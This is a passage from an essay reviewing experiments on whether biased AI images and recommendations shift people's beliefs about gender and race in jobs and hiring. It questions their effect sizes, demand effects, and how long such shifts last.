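Participants also chose between a man and a woman for each job from their photographs. The study's test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing the mostly male pictures and 64% after the balanced ones. A gap of 25 points is very large for a single viewing. The clear preference for women after balanced pictures is also odd, because people who had simply learned the gender mix from the pictures should have split their choices evenly. Participants may have preferred the women in the photographs for other reasons, or guessed what the experiment was about. Nobody made hiring choices without first seeing a set of pictures, so there is no baseline to settle this.

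The effects are much smaller for familiar jobs. In their 2024 study of online images, Guilbeault and colleagues first compared Google Images with census data on 685 occupations. On average, men made up about 54% of the workers and 57.5% of the people in the pictures, while news text leaned towards neither gender. They then ran a search experiment on occupations such as programmer, poet and social worker. It was much like their later experiment on age, but had an extra group that uploaded descriptions from Google News instead of pictures. The 423 people who finished rated an occupation after every search, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

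The researchers measured how far each rating was from zero. Ratings were 0.06 further from zero in the image group than in the text and control groups, which hardly differed from each other. That is 3% of the length of the scale. The difference was much larger for some occupations. People who had read descriptions rated "model" −0.32, while people who had looked for pictures rated it −0.62. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts on the same kind of scale, so only about a seventh of that difference carried over to what people believed. *Representativeness and face-ism* credits Kay (2015) with an older experiment, which found that image results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%.

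### Advice about a particular person

Chatbots and screening tools also give opinions about individuals. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such opinions in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and picked the traits that fitted their first impression from a list of traits stereotypical of women, traits stereotypical of men, and neutral traits. They did this first alone, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI.

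People stereotyped somewhat on their own and much more when the recommendations followed the stereotypes. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the pattern. In the second experiment, the choices of the 191 participants showed 46% of the bias in recommendations that followed the stereotypes, but only 29% of the bias in recommendations that contradicted them.

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice spreads better when it reinforces stereotypes, which would give old norms a built-in advantage if it were true of AI systems in general. But these percentages measure where people ended up, and people started out on the stereotyped side. If they start with 10% of the available bias and advice in either direction moves them by 40 points, they end at 50% or −30%. The second figure looks like weaker persuasion even though the advice moved them equally far.

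Other results from the same experiments suggest some real resistance, but only to advice about men. Participants accepted the two kinds of advice about women equally often, but were less willing to describe men with traits typical of women. When GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions instead of listing traits, the gap between the two kinds of advice shrank to six percentage points (51% against 45%) and was no longer statistically significant.

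An AI's advice can strongly influence hiring choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI that preferred applicants of certain races. Participants chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025). With a biased AI, they picked the applicants it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to the summary of the study in *BiasLab* (2026).

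All of these applicants were men, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a preference for one gender as readily. If they would, the effect on women would depend on the model. According to the University of Washington, three language models in an earlier audit favoured women's names only 11% of the time. Most of the newer paired audits found that models preferred women in hiring but recommended lower pay for them. A recruiter who followed those models would copy both biases.

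### From a few minutes to a lasting norm

These experiments leave little doubt that biased output can change people's answers, but they are much weaker evidence that it can hold back a change in social norms.

Some of the measured shift could come from demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researchers expect and go along with it. Participants who have just seen a hundred screens of male financial managers can easily guess the expected answer when asked again who looks like a financial manager. Comparing them with the control group doesn't rule this out, because the control group saw fractals, which gave no hint of an expected answer.

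Glickman and Sharot have a partial answer to this. In the task with moving dots, participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence of the two was about equal. People are probably not faking an influence they don't notice. Glickman and Sharot also argue that people are more vulnerable to a bias they haven't noticed, since they won't correct for it. But in this task participants had no strong views and no obvious reason to please anyone. A better test for gender would show people the pictures one week and have them choose applicants the next, in what appears to be an unrelated study.

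The longest follow-up in these experiments was three days, in the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues. After their searches, participants took a test of how quickly they paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger association than the control group, by 0.11 on the test's standard score, but not a significantly stronger one than the group who had searched for text. Three days later, only the image group still differed significantly from the control group. The researchers treat this as suggestive, because scores on the test were less stable across their studies than people's stated beliefs, and psychologists dispute the test's reliability. Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long the effects they found last.

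Short exposure is a weaker objection if people see such pictures every day. Vlasceanu and Amodio point out that a single viewing changed people's choices and everyday exposure may add up, and *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) makes a similar argument about films and other media. Whether it adds up depends mainly on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose one session a day moves people 15% of the way towards a picture that is 30 points from what they would otherwise believe. They will eventually start each day only half a point from their usual belief if nine tenths of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, but 17 points away if one tenth fades. The immediate effect is the same size in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them if they stop measuring after an hour.

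The other common reply is that biased output reaches many people. Stable Diffusion had an estimated 10 million users when Glickman and Sharot wrote, and far more people see generated pictures without making any. Even a temporary shift could affect many hiring decisions if enough recruiters experience it. But a larger audience doesn't make the shift last longer in any one person, and a norm has to persist after people stop looking at the pictures.

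People also learn about jobs from other sources, such as accountants they know and films about doctors. This may be why searching for pictures affected beliefs about familiar jobs much less than beliefs about wig makers. Those other sources can be skewed too. If a company replaces stock photographs of male managers with generated pictures of male managers, its audience sees nothing new. A generator slows change only when its pictures are more outdated than the ones people would have seen instead. Some newer generators draw mostly women, so the influence that worries researchers would push beliefs in the other direction.

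Glickman and Sharot warn that children may be more easily influenced because their ideas about the world are less settled. The participants in their own experiments were adults, with an average age of about 31 in the experiment on financial managers. A school could test this by giving some classes an unmodified image generator and others one that draws women and men equally often, then comparing which subjects the pupils choose a year or two later.

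Students' choices of subject would also reflect social norms more directly than anything these experiments measured. Participants estimated percentages, described strangers and made hiring decisions with no consequences. A father who has seen hundreds of pictures of male engineers may overestimate how many engineers are men and still encourage his daughter to become one.
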